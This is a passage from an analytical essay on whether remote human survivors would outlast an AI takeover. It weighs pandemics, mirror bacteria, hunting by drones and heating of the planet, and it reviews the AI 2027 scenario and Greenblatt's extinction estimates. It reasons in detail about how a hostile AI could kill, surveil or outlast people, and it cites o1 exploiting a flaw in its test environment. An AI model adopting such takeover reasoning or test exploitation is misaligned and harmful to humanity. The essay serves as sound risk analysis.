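Baum and Adams call places like these "open" refuges, because goods and some people still passed through, while "closed" refuges allow no contact at all. The more contagious Omicron variant was harder for both Western Australia and China to keep out. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after most of its people had been vaccinated. Shanghai imposed a lockdown so strict that residents ran short of food. Baum and Adams concluded that only a closed refuge might work against a disease that spreads as easily as Omicron. China gave up its zero-COVID policy in December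 2022, and most of its population caught the virus within weeks.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations with more than 250,000 people as possible refuges, based on their population, location, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, according to the University of Otago. They wanted places that could rebuild a technological civilisation, so they left out small islands that might keep people alive just as well. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* adds that closing an island nation's borders can be worth the economic cost if a pandemic is severe enough.

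COVID-19 partly tested a later version of the ranking. Baum and Adams list the official death rates of its ten highest-rated islands up to January 2022. New Zealand had about 1 death per 100,000 people, Australia 11 and Iceland 12, the three lowest rates of the ten. But Trinidad and Tobago had 228, not far below the United States. The sea made borders easier to close, but people still had to close them early and keep them closed.

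An infrastructure attack would disrupt the governments, laboratories and food deliveries that these refuges depended on, but villagers can block a road without any of them. The attack would also ground aircraft and cut off fuel, which would slow the spread of disease between continents. But hungry people leaving the cities on foot could bring an infection to farms that few strangers had visited before.

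### Outbreaks that spread unnoticed

Most of these defences began with a warning. American Samoa's governor and the guards at Shishmaref knew about the epidemic before it could reach them. A disease that infected people for a long time before anyone fell visibly ill would remove that warning.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the United States could protect itself in three kinds of outbreak. In the "fast" scenario, everybody soon knows about the outbreak, but essential workers must be protected before it reaches them. The study recommends stockpiling reusable masks and equipment to clean the air. In the "silent" scenario, much of the population is infected before anyone shows symptoms, so stockpiled masks don't help until someone detects the outbreak. The study therefore recommends constant genetic testing of waste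 water at ten large international airports and of nose swabs from 10,000 volunteers, to look for any unusual infection rather than a list of known ones. In the "saturating" scenario, the disease multiplies and persists in the environment, and people need shelters with filtered air.

Patel and colleagues think physical defences against all three are plausible, but they deliberately assume that the government acts quickly and nearly everyone cooperates. That assumption would fail if an AI had already disabled the laboratories or could control what officials heard.

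Closing a border against an outbreak that spreads unnoticed can fail because people close it after the infection is already inside or let in infected travellers who feel well. Both happened in 1918, even though influenza usually causes symptoms within a few days. Most countries that tried to quarantine ships failed for these reasons, according to *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from that pandemic. Fiji and Tahiti released passengers without symptoms, and Tahiti lost almost a fifth of its people.

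People who rarely meet outsiders can escape an epidemic without being warned about it. The remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji were the only part of the South Pacific where McLeod and colleagues could find no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922. Few places are now so cut off. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* reports that by 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and describes timely quarantine as unrealistic for most of them. Several Pacific countries closed their airports in 2020 and avoided a COVID-19 outbreak until 2022, which shows that this view was too pessimistic for a disease people know about.

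Many millions of people might have some protection from a fast outbreak, counting everyone in villages that could block their roads in time. If the disease spread unnoticed, the number would fall towards those who were already isolated. The clearest examples are the roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted groups, whom the tournament forecasters cited. Many other remote villages get visitors only a few times a year, but nobody has counted them.

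### The fungus that killed the frogs

The best-documented case of a disease wiping out whole species is in amphibians. A fungus that attacks their skin, which they need to breathe and to control their water balance, contributed to the decline of at least 501 species over half a century. Scheele, McDonald and colleagues (2019) made the first worldwide count and presume that 90 of these species are extinct. A further 124 have lost more than 90 percent of their numbers, according to National Geographic's *Amphibian 'apocalypse' caused by most destructive pathogen ever*.

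Remoteness did not save these animals. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* describes how many species vanished from habitats that looked pristine, which puzzled biologists for years. The declines peaked in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the fungus until the late 1990s. They are still working out where it had spread. In *Overcoming Detection Lag in a Cryptic Panzootic*, Boyette, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) link it to unexplained losses in Brazil's Atlantic Forest.

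Deadly diseases usually stop spreading because they run out of hosts, but the fungus did not run out. Some amphibians carry it without dying, as *Amphibian chytridiomycosis* explains, so it can stay in a stream after the vulnerable species there have almost gone. It also survives for a time in water. The last few frogs of a species could therefore catch it without meeting one another.

The 90 extinctions are weaker evidence about humans than their number suggests. The 501 species were about one in 16 of those known to science, and the 90 that died out were about one in 90. Scheele and colleagues found the worst effects in species with small ranges, in wet climates and at high elevations. If a frog species lives only on one cool mountainside, a single outbreak can reach all of it. Humans live in deserts, on ice and on every large island, and they can learn what is killing them and move away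 from it. But the frogs do show that a disease can kill off a scattered species.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things have mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life, so it would have to come from a laboratory.

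In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other organisms that keep bacterial numbers down in nature. Both might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that such a bacterium could plausibly cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through some environments like an invasive species. Few existing antibiotics would work against it. Scientists might develop new treatments for people, but probably could not protect every threatened species.

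If mirror bacteria lived in soil and water, people could catch them without meeting anyone. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that there would be a continuing risk of fatal infection wherever the bacteria were widespread. Remote farmers might then be worse off than city people in buildings with filtered air, because farmers work in the soil, drink from streams and depend on crops and animals that could also fall ill. One release could reach places that nobody had visited, which would make Premise 3 of the argument from dispersal false.

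Scientists widely discussed the danger of mirror life in 2025 and 2026 but did not settle how to prevent it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that making mirror life was a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes him but reports that prevention is proving difficult. Mirror-image molecules on their own could make useful, long-lasting medicines, and WHO does not consider them a focus of concern. The dispute is largely about how far research on these molecules can go before it makes a living organism possible. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict work towards mirror organisms.

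Several American funders have refused to pay for research that aims to create mirror life, while the British funding body UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US National Academies held a workshop on the risks, benefits and possible rules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) urged the United States to commit publicly to never making it and to work with China on shared restraint. It argues that prevention has to come first because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would help with monitoring but would not stop an infection.

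WHO says the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Kalra and colleagues report expert estimates of a few decades. These estimates give limited reassurance about an AI capable of taking over the world, because it might do the research faster than people would.

The harm mirror bacteria would do is also uncertain. Much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for them, so they might grow slowly or only in some places. They might also take years to spread across a continent, and might never reach cold or dry regions in dangerous numbers. Nobody can safely test how they would grow and spread outdoors. The warnings show that distance does not protect people from every possible disease, but not that mirror bacteria would kill everybody.

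### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story that combines disease with other means is *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to merge into a single system, Consensus-1, which people trust. By 2030 its robot factories have filled large parts of the oceans and need the land where people live. It infects almost everyone with diseases that spread unnoticed, and most people die within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors.

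The story covers those survivors in half a sentence, which gives people in bunkers and sailors on submarines as examples and does not mention the hundreds of millions who farm far from cities. It also assumes that a silent outbreak reaches nearly all of these farmers. But Consensus-1 avoids several difficulties that would hamper an AI in 2026. It never has to attack the infrastructure it depends on, and its factories were already producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The disease only has to reduce the number of people left for its drones to kill.

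In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that this victory comes too easily. He pointed out that the story gives the attacker extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though doctors in it have cured most diseases. He suggested that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these could reduce spread by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

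Researchers usually put the R₀ of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, at 12 to 18. A 20-fold reduction would bring R₀ below 1, so measles could not keep spreading, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and outbreaks would continue more slowly. Buterin's claim that such measures would stop every existing airborne disease therefore holds only if the reduction is in the upper part of his range.

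Buterin sets three conditions: local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Kokotajlo answered in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in this ending people never learn how to make AIs loyal to them, so they would have no trustworthy AI to build or run the defences. The two are partly describing different scenarios. Buterin's argument is strongest if several AIs of similar ability exist and some of them help people, and it is weak if every capable AI is on the same side.

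Buterin's defences would mostly protect cities, where buildings have electricity for sensors and filters. Remote villages would still benefit, because fewer infected people would leave the cities to visit them. An attack on infrastructure would remove much of this protection. Buterin accepts that his points about disease do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could produce a sudden, complete victory.

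He also argues that even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would risk losing that position if an attack partly failed. This applies to an AI that still has strong opponents, since one that had already defeated them would have much less to lose.

### If the outbreak missed one person in a hundred

Suppose an outbreak reached 99 percent of humanity and killed everyone it reached. The other 82 million people would survive because it never reached them, so most would still live in intact communities, with their families, fields and animals.

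Premise 2 would probably hold, since 82 million people is thousands of times more than the species needs to survive. It could weaken later if the disease persisted in animals or in people who carried it without symptoms. Villages would then have to keep avoiding one another, and small groups whose members never find partners from outside eventually die out.

Premise 3 would also hold for these people, because the disease would have failed to reach them and the AI would need another way to kill them. How much the outbreak helped the AI would depend on whether the people it missed were also the hardest to find. If disease and drones each independently missed one person in a hundred, together they would miss one in 10,000, or 820,000 people. If they missed exactly the same people, 82 million would survive. RAND's point that each method can be less thorough in a combined attack assumes that the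 misses are closer to independent.

Some of the people an infection failed to reach would probably also be hard to find, while others would be easy to find. A family that hunts in dense forest and avoids strangers is hard to infect and hard to spot with a camera. An atoll with no airport may be safe from the infection, but its houses and gardens are easy to see from the air. Many villages that survived by closing their roads would also be easy to find, because their fields would still be visible.

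An outbreak that killed 99% of people would save the machines much less than 99% of their searching. If everyone were equally easy to find, reducing humanity from 8.2 billion to 5,000 would take about 14 search times, and starting from the 82 million survivors would still take almost 10. If people varied in how easy they were to find as widely as in the most unequal case of the search model, and the disease killed those the machines would have found first, it would save only 99 of about 1.6 million search times.

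The survival of anyone the outbreak missed would then depend on whether the AI had machines that could reach them and a reason to send those machines (premise 4).

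## Whether an AI would hunt, ignore or outlast the survivors

An AI with machines that could reach a mountain village would still need a reason to send them. It could hunt the villagers, ignore them, or outlast them by pursuing its own projects until the villagers died out or had nowhere left to live. What the AI would gain or lose from each choice depends on how secure it is.

| | An AI that barely holds power | An AI with uncontested control |
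|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Takes machines away from defence and repairs, for little extra safety | Costs a tiny share of its resources and removes a tiny risk |
| Ignore | Frees machines for urgent work, but leaves people who might help a rival | Saves a tiny cost, but calls for occasional surveillance |
| Outlast | Works only if the AI itself lasts long enough | Costs nothing extra if its factories would ruin the land anyway |

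Hunting the survivors is rational if the AI wants people dead for its own reasons, or if the danger they pose justifies the effort of finding them. Otherwise, ignoring them makes more sense. Outlasting them suits an AI that can wait and has no wish to protect people from what it builds.

### An AI that barely holds power

Suppose an AI has disabled the world's grids and now runs a few guarded power stations, data centres and factories. Soldiers still attack these sites, and a second AI may control others. Any drone sent to find sweet-potato farmers in New Guinea is one fewer to guard a power line, which the farmers can't reach anyway. The AI would do better to leave the farmers for later, as the forecasters who compared such people to raccoons expected.

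An AI would have far more reason to kill soldiers, engineers and officials, most of whom live in or near cities, than scattered rural survivors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of humanity, because it would have more trouble making victory nearly certain without doing so. Paul Christiano took a similar view in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He added that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

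A weak AI therefore has the strongest motive for mass killing but is the least able to finish it. The motive also weakens as the killing goes on, because destroying the last army that could storm a data centre would make the AI much safer, while killing the people in one more valley would hardly make it any safer. Remote villages would be in more danger if there were many rogue AIs. Greenblatt points out that at least one of them would then be more likely to gain from mass death, such as from a pandemic, and that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

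### Whether survivors could become a threat

Villagers who farm by hand could not hurt an AI with uncontested control, but their descendants might. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and that the second might be a real problem for the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt.

How much this matters depends on how long rebuilding would take, and nobody has a reliable estimate. About 230 years passed between the first practical steam engine and the first electronic computers, and roughly another 80 before today's AI. Books and scrap metal might save survivors a century or more, though a shortage of fuel, trade and people would slow them down. Even if they rebuilt in 50 years, the AI would have decades to notice.

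The early steps would also be hard to hide, because blast furnaces, mines and power lines are much easier to see than vegetable gardens. A pair of European satellites already photographs most of the world's land every five days. If survivors needed ten years to get from their first furnace to anything dangerous, and a yearly check had only an even chance of spotting them, they would have about one chance in 1,000 of escaping notice throughout. Once the AI spotted a workshop, it could destroy it without having to search the whole continent.

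Some survivors would not have to start from nothing. An army bunker might contain working computers, and somebody with solar panels and a few good chips might have a copy of a capable AI model on a disk. A rival AI could also recruit people to carry parts, repair machines or cut cables. Arranging this would take weeks rather than generations. The AI would have good reason to hunt such people, but they are a small minority of those who would survive by growing their own food.

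According to another reply to Soares, guarding every human with several superintelligent AIs would take little energy compared with what human bodies use. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

If he is right, a secure AI would gain almost nothing by hunting the survivors, but it would also lose almost nothing. The Galápagos goat campaigns suggest that searching all the world's land might cost less than a year of today's military spending, and even many times that sum would be trivial to an AI that owned everything. Christiano argues that with so little to gain or lose, even a tiny preference for or against people would decide the matter. This weakens the claim that survivors would be safe because killing them is not worth the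 effort. That claim is much stronger for an AI with urgent uses for its machines than for one with machines to spare.

### People with nothing worth taking

Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, treats the problem as one of robbery. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants something they produce. If it takes everything, it gets a large haul, S, in the first year and a small one, s, in each later year, because people stop producing what they cannot keep. If it takes only a share, it gets a moderate amount, T, every year. It does better to hold back if

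δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, the discount factor, is what a unit of next year's income is worth to the AI now. If S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, the AI should hold back whenever δ is above about 0.84. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan.

He also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take what people have. If people produce only enough to live on, robbing them wastes energy and computing power, so the AI will either pay them in advance to produce more or ignore them. Villagers who provide for themselves already produce little more than they need, so his model supports the view that an AI would ignore them.

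The model depends on the AI wanting what people produce, but in a village the land is worth more than the villagers' output. A hectare that yields a tonne of grain provides about four megawatt-hours of food energy a year, and a solar farm on the same hectare could easily produce a hundred times as much electricity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that trade does not always pay better than taking the other side's land. Europeans did not find it most profitable to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their territory. Cars made most working horses worth less than the hay they ate, and many were sent to glue factories.

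### Growth that leaves nowhere to live

The simplest way for an AI to outlast the survivors is to do nothing and let their numbers dwindle. This could work on a few dozen isolated bands, since very small groups eventually die out. It would probably fail against hundreds of millions of farmers. If the population of 390 million survivors in the middle estimate grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach almost eight billion after 300 years.

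The industry the AI would build in the meantime is a more serious danger. In response to the forecasting tournament's argument, AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* grants that an AI might not bother with remote people as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation, but argues that the side effects of its industry would kill them. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and a pandemic runs into immune people, but an industrial base that keeps doubling stops only when it runs out of matter and energy. The AI might cover the Earth with factories and data centres, heat it, capture the Sun's light or take the planet apart for materials.

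Yudkowsky and Soares expect much the same. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the most likely outcome of a rush to superintelligence as an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, explains that the book's extinction story is not a prediction, because many different paths lead to the same end. Objecting to one weapon or plot therefore does little to weaken their argument, which depends on whether an AI would keep expanding and whether it would care enough to work around people.

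*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the expansion could go. Binder starts from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that AI can do all human work and that the economy can build its own workers. He finds that such an economy, using 2017 production methods, could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction time. Today's economy grows more slowly largely because extra factories are useless without people to staff them.

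Growth would be slower at first, since few robots or automated factories exist yet. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take another two. Without fossil fuels, later doublings would take closer to two years each.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what this would do to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy. With growth of about 1 percent a year, the planet could become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. They estimate the rise in temperature, ΔT, as

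ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the normal surface temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3), and S is now the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre). Human energy use currently adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, which has almost no effect.

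Balbi and Lingam discuss three levels of warming. A rapid rise of 6 °C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, much of the Earth could become too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could start losing its water. Under their formula, reaching these levels takes roughly 9, 10 and 12 doublings of today's energy use. The next table combines these doublings with Binder's growth rates, including his slow start.

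| Growth in energy use | 6 °C warmer | 12 °C warmer | 42 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, the average since 1800 | 315 years | 350 years | 420 years |
| Doubling every two years after a slow start | 20 years | 22 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every year after a slow start | 13 years | 14 years | 16 years |

These figures are rough. The formula assumes that the planet has already adjusted to the extra heat, but the oceans would delay the warming by some years. It also leaves out changes in the atmosphere that could make the warming worse. People might survive near the poles at 12 °C of warming, but if energy use doubled every year, it would reach the level that causes 42 °C of warming about two years later.

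Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that panels catch would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collect. Panels would have to cover a fifth of the planet's surface, an area equal to two-thirds of all land, to warm it by 6 °C, so farmers would lose their fields to panels well before the heat drove them out.

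None of this requires the AI to find the survivors or even know that they exist, so detection rates, hiding places and closed roads make no difference. Everyone would still die even if the first four premises of the argument from dispersal were true, because premise 5 would be false. RAND's team reached a similar conclusion about deliberate heating of the planet.

An AI could stop heating the Earth before it got that hot, since heat makes machines harder to cool, although many can work at temperatures that would kill a person. The AI could also build the industry that uses the most power in space, which would spare the Earth for a time. But Soares notes that the Earth would freeze if the AI then surrounded the Sun with energy collectors.

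An AI that had wrecked the world's industry would also have to grow from a much smaller base. If it began with a thousandth of today's energy supply, it would need ten more doublings, which would take at least ten more years.

### Whether a powerful AI would stop growing

Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for the easygoing AI some people hope for, one that would use a few gigawatts and want no more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training an AI on harder problems makes it more persistent. In one security test, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had the copy print the answer.

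Although the o1 case is good evidence that an AI can persist at a task it was given, it only weakly supports the claim that an AI would want unlimited energy. The point about companies applies only until the takeover, since no company could replace a contented AI that already ruled the world. Greenblatt gives a better reason to expect growth. If several AIs hold some power and even one wants to expand quickly, growth will be rapid unless the others stop that AI or they all reach an agreement.

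### What it would cost to spare people

Industrial growth kills people only if the AI will not work around them. Greenblatt thinks keeping everyone alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, most of which lie around other stars. For example, if an AI could gather resources for ten billion years, a one-month delay would be one part in 120 billion of that time.

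An AI could spare people without sparing their villages, for example by keeping humans in shelters while it boils the oceans. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than shelters, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

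The sceptics do not dispute that sparing the survivors would take very little of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI which had enclosed the Sun would lose 0.45 billionths of the energy it collected by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. He also could not grant every such request, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion of them.

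Christiano answers that people do spend tiny amounts on many things. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is only about $100, and humanity spends far more on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods most people do not believe in. He thinks preferences form messily, so an AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that made it. Yudkowsky's comparison refutes the argument that an AI would spare us because the universe is large, which is all he meant it to do, but it does not show how likely an AI is to care.

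In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to like people just by encountering the idea in training, and they think its other preferences would distort any such liking. People who love nature might still want to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to change them. It could also misunderstand what caring involves. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them.

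Their examples give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive. They describe seven ways an AI could care about people badly, and four of these leave living people with bodies, though often miserable, controlled or manipulated ones. They stress that these are illustrations and that they do not expect an AI to care about people at all.

### Greenblatt's estimates

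Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average, and he traces his 25 percent chance of extinction to three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead or transformed | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not killed everyone | 5% |

Being scattered might protect people from the second and third causes, which together account for about nine points. It does not protect them from industrial expansion, which accounts for 15 points, unless the expansion stops early.

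For that largest cause, he starts with an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or it might expect something in return from others who do. These others could be aliens it meets later, or distant parties it can never contact but whose behaviour it tries to predict and reward. He then allows for three situations in which a small motive would not be enough:

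- **Impatience.** An AI that values next year at 10 percent less than this year would lose almost 1 percent of everything it cares about by waiting a month. That is millions of times more than the billionth a patient AI would lose.
- **Competition.** If rival AIs double their industry every year, one that pauses for a month ends up about 6 percent behind, and one that pauses for a year has half as much as the others.
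- **Neglect.** An AI might want people to live and never get round to it, as human organisations rarely do a good job of cheap, minor tasks unrelated to their main work.

He puts the chance of these exceptions at about 20 percent, then lowers it to 15 percent because some AIs might care about people enough to overcome them. Multiplying 85 percent by 85 percent gives about a 72 percent chance that the motive exists and is strong enough. He lowers the remaining 28 percent to 25 percent because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. This is his estimate of the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, and it includes the 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

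The result depends heavily on the first number, the probability that an AI would care even slightly about people. One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but put that probability at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Of the possible reasons for an AI to care, the commenter gave about 1 percent to preferences from training, 1 percent to bargains with people elsewhere in a quantum multiverse, and 5 to 10 percent to trade with aliens. The low figure for training is reasonable, because if developers knew how to make an AI truly care about people, it probably would not have taken over.

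Replacing 85 percent with 12.5 percent in Greenblatt's method gives an 11 percent chance that the motive exists and is strong enough. If everything else stays in proportion, the chance of extinction from industrial expansion rises from 15 percent to about 48 percent. Neither the 85 percent nor the 12.5 percent comes from data, so the difference mostly reflects how each person imagines an AI's preferences.

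Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In comments on Soares's essay, he first gave a one in three chance that a takeover would kill everyone, then lowered his estimate to about a 20 percent chance that it would kill more than 99 percent of people. His 2025 estimate for extinction is slightly higher, at 25 percent. He thinks such differences should rarely change what anyone does, because a takeover that spared everyone would still leave humanity powerless. But the differences matter a great deal for the fate of scattered survivors.

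Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is an AI grabbing resources to win a war against another AI, rather than an AI killing people because it does not care about them at all. Soares disagrees because he expects one AI to gain such a large advantage that any fight would be short. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that competition makes it hard for anyone to stick to slow growth. If so, an AI might destroy the farmers' land even though it would have preferred to leave them alone.

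### The risks of waiting

Waiting for the survivors to die out is a good plan only if the AI expects to last that long. In the meantime, survivors may rebuild, a rival may appear, or a fault may spread through the AI's machines. The table shows how a constant yearly risk of losing power adds up.

| Yearly chance of losing power | Still in power after 5 years | Still in power after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
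| 10% | 59% | Almost no chance |
| 1% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

An AI that will probably lose power within a decade has good reason to discount the future, however long its backup copies might last. Thompson's reason for expecting an AI to be patient, that it can live forever, is therefore not enough.

A high risk also doesn't necessarily give an AI reason to hunt villagers, because killing them removes only the risk they pose. Suppose the total risk is 1 percent a year and remote farmers account for a thousandth of it. Killing them all would raise the AI's chance of lasting 300 years from 4.90 percent to 4.92 percent. The AI would probably gain more by using the same machines to guard against rivals and breakdowns.

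An AI could keep expanding while it waited for the survivors to die. If it were worried about rivals, it would want to expand as fast as it could, and that expansion would eventually kill the survivors.

### Five years and 300 years

An AI that cared only about the next five years would have little reason to hunt remote farmers, because they could not rebuild in that time and searching their valleys would use up machines it needed elsewhere. The AI would take land near its mines and power stations and do nothing to protect anyone. Its waste heat would be harmless, since five years of growth at Binder's starting pace would warm the planet by only a few hundredths of a degree. Such an AI could be a disaster for cities and barely affect a distant village. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is less likely to attempt a takeover, because it has less to gain and more reason to accept a deal.

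An AI that hurries because it has a rival is much more dangerous. It may care about the distant future and still refuse to accept a month's delay, and it will not stop after five years. Villagers would be safest if the rivals exhausted each other before either could build much, and in the most danger if both kept growing.

Over 300 years, the main threat to survivors shifts from hunting towards the AI's growing energy use. If that use doubled only every 30 years, growing about 2.3 percent a year, it would double ten times and reach the 12 °C level. Farmers who had escaped every search would still need somewhere cool enough to grow food. If the AI cared about them a little, they might live in shelters or on land it had set aside. Otherwise, their best hope would be that it left the Earth, stopped growing or lost power first. Even a fairly kind AI may not save them. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff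 probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years of a smooth transition to superintelligence that was "somewhat nice".

The planet could quickly go from safe to deadly. At Binder's fastest pace, energy use after ten years would be enough to warm the Earth by less than 1 °C, and most remote villages could still be farming normally. Four years later, it would be enough for nearly 12 °C of warming.
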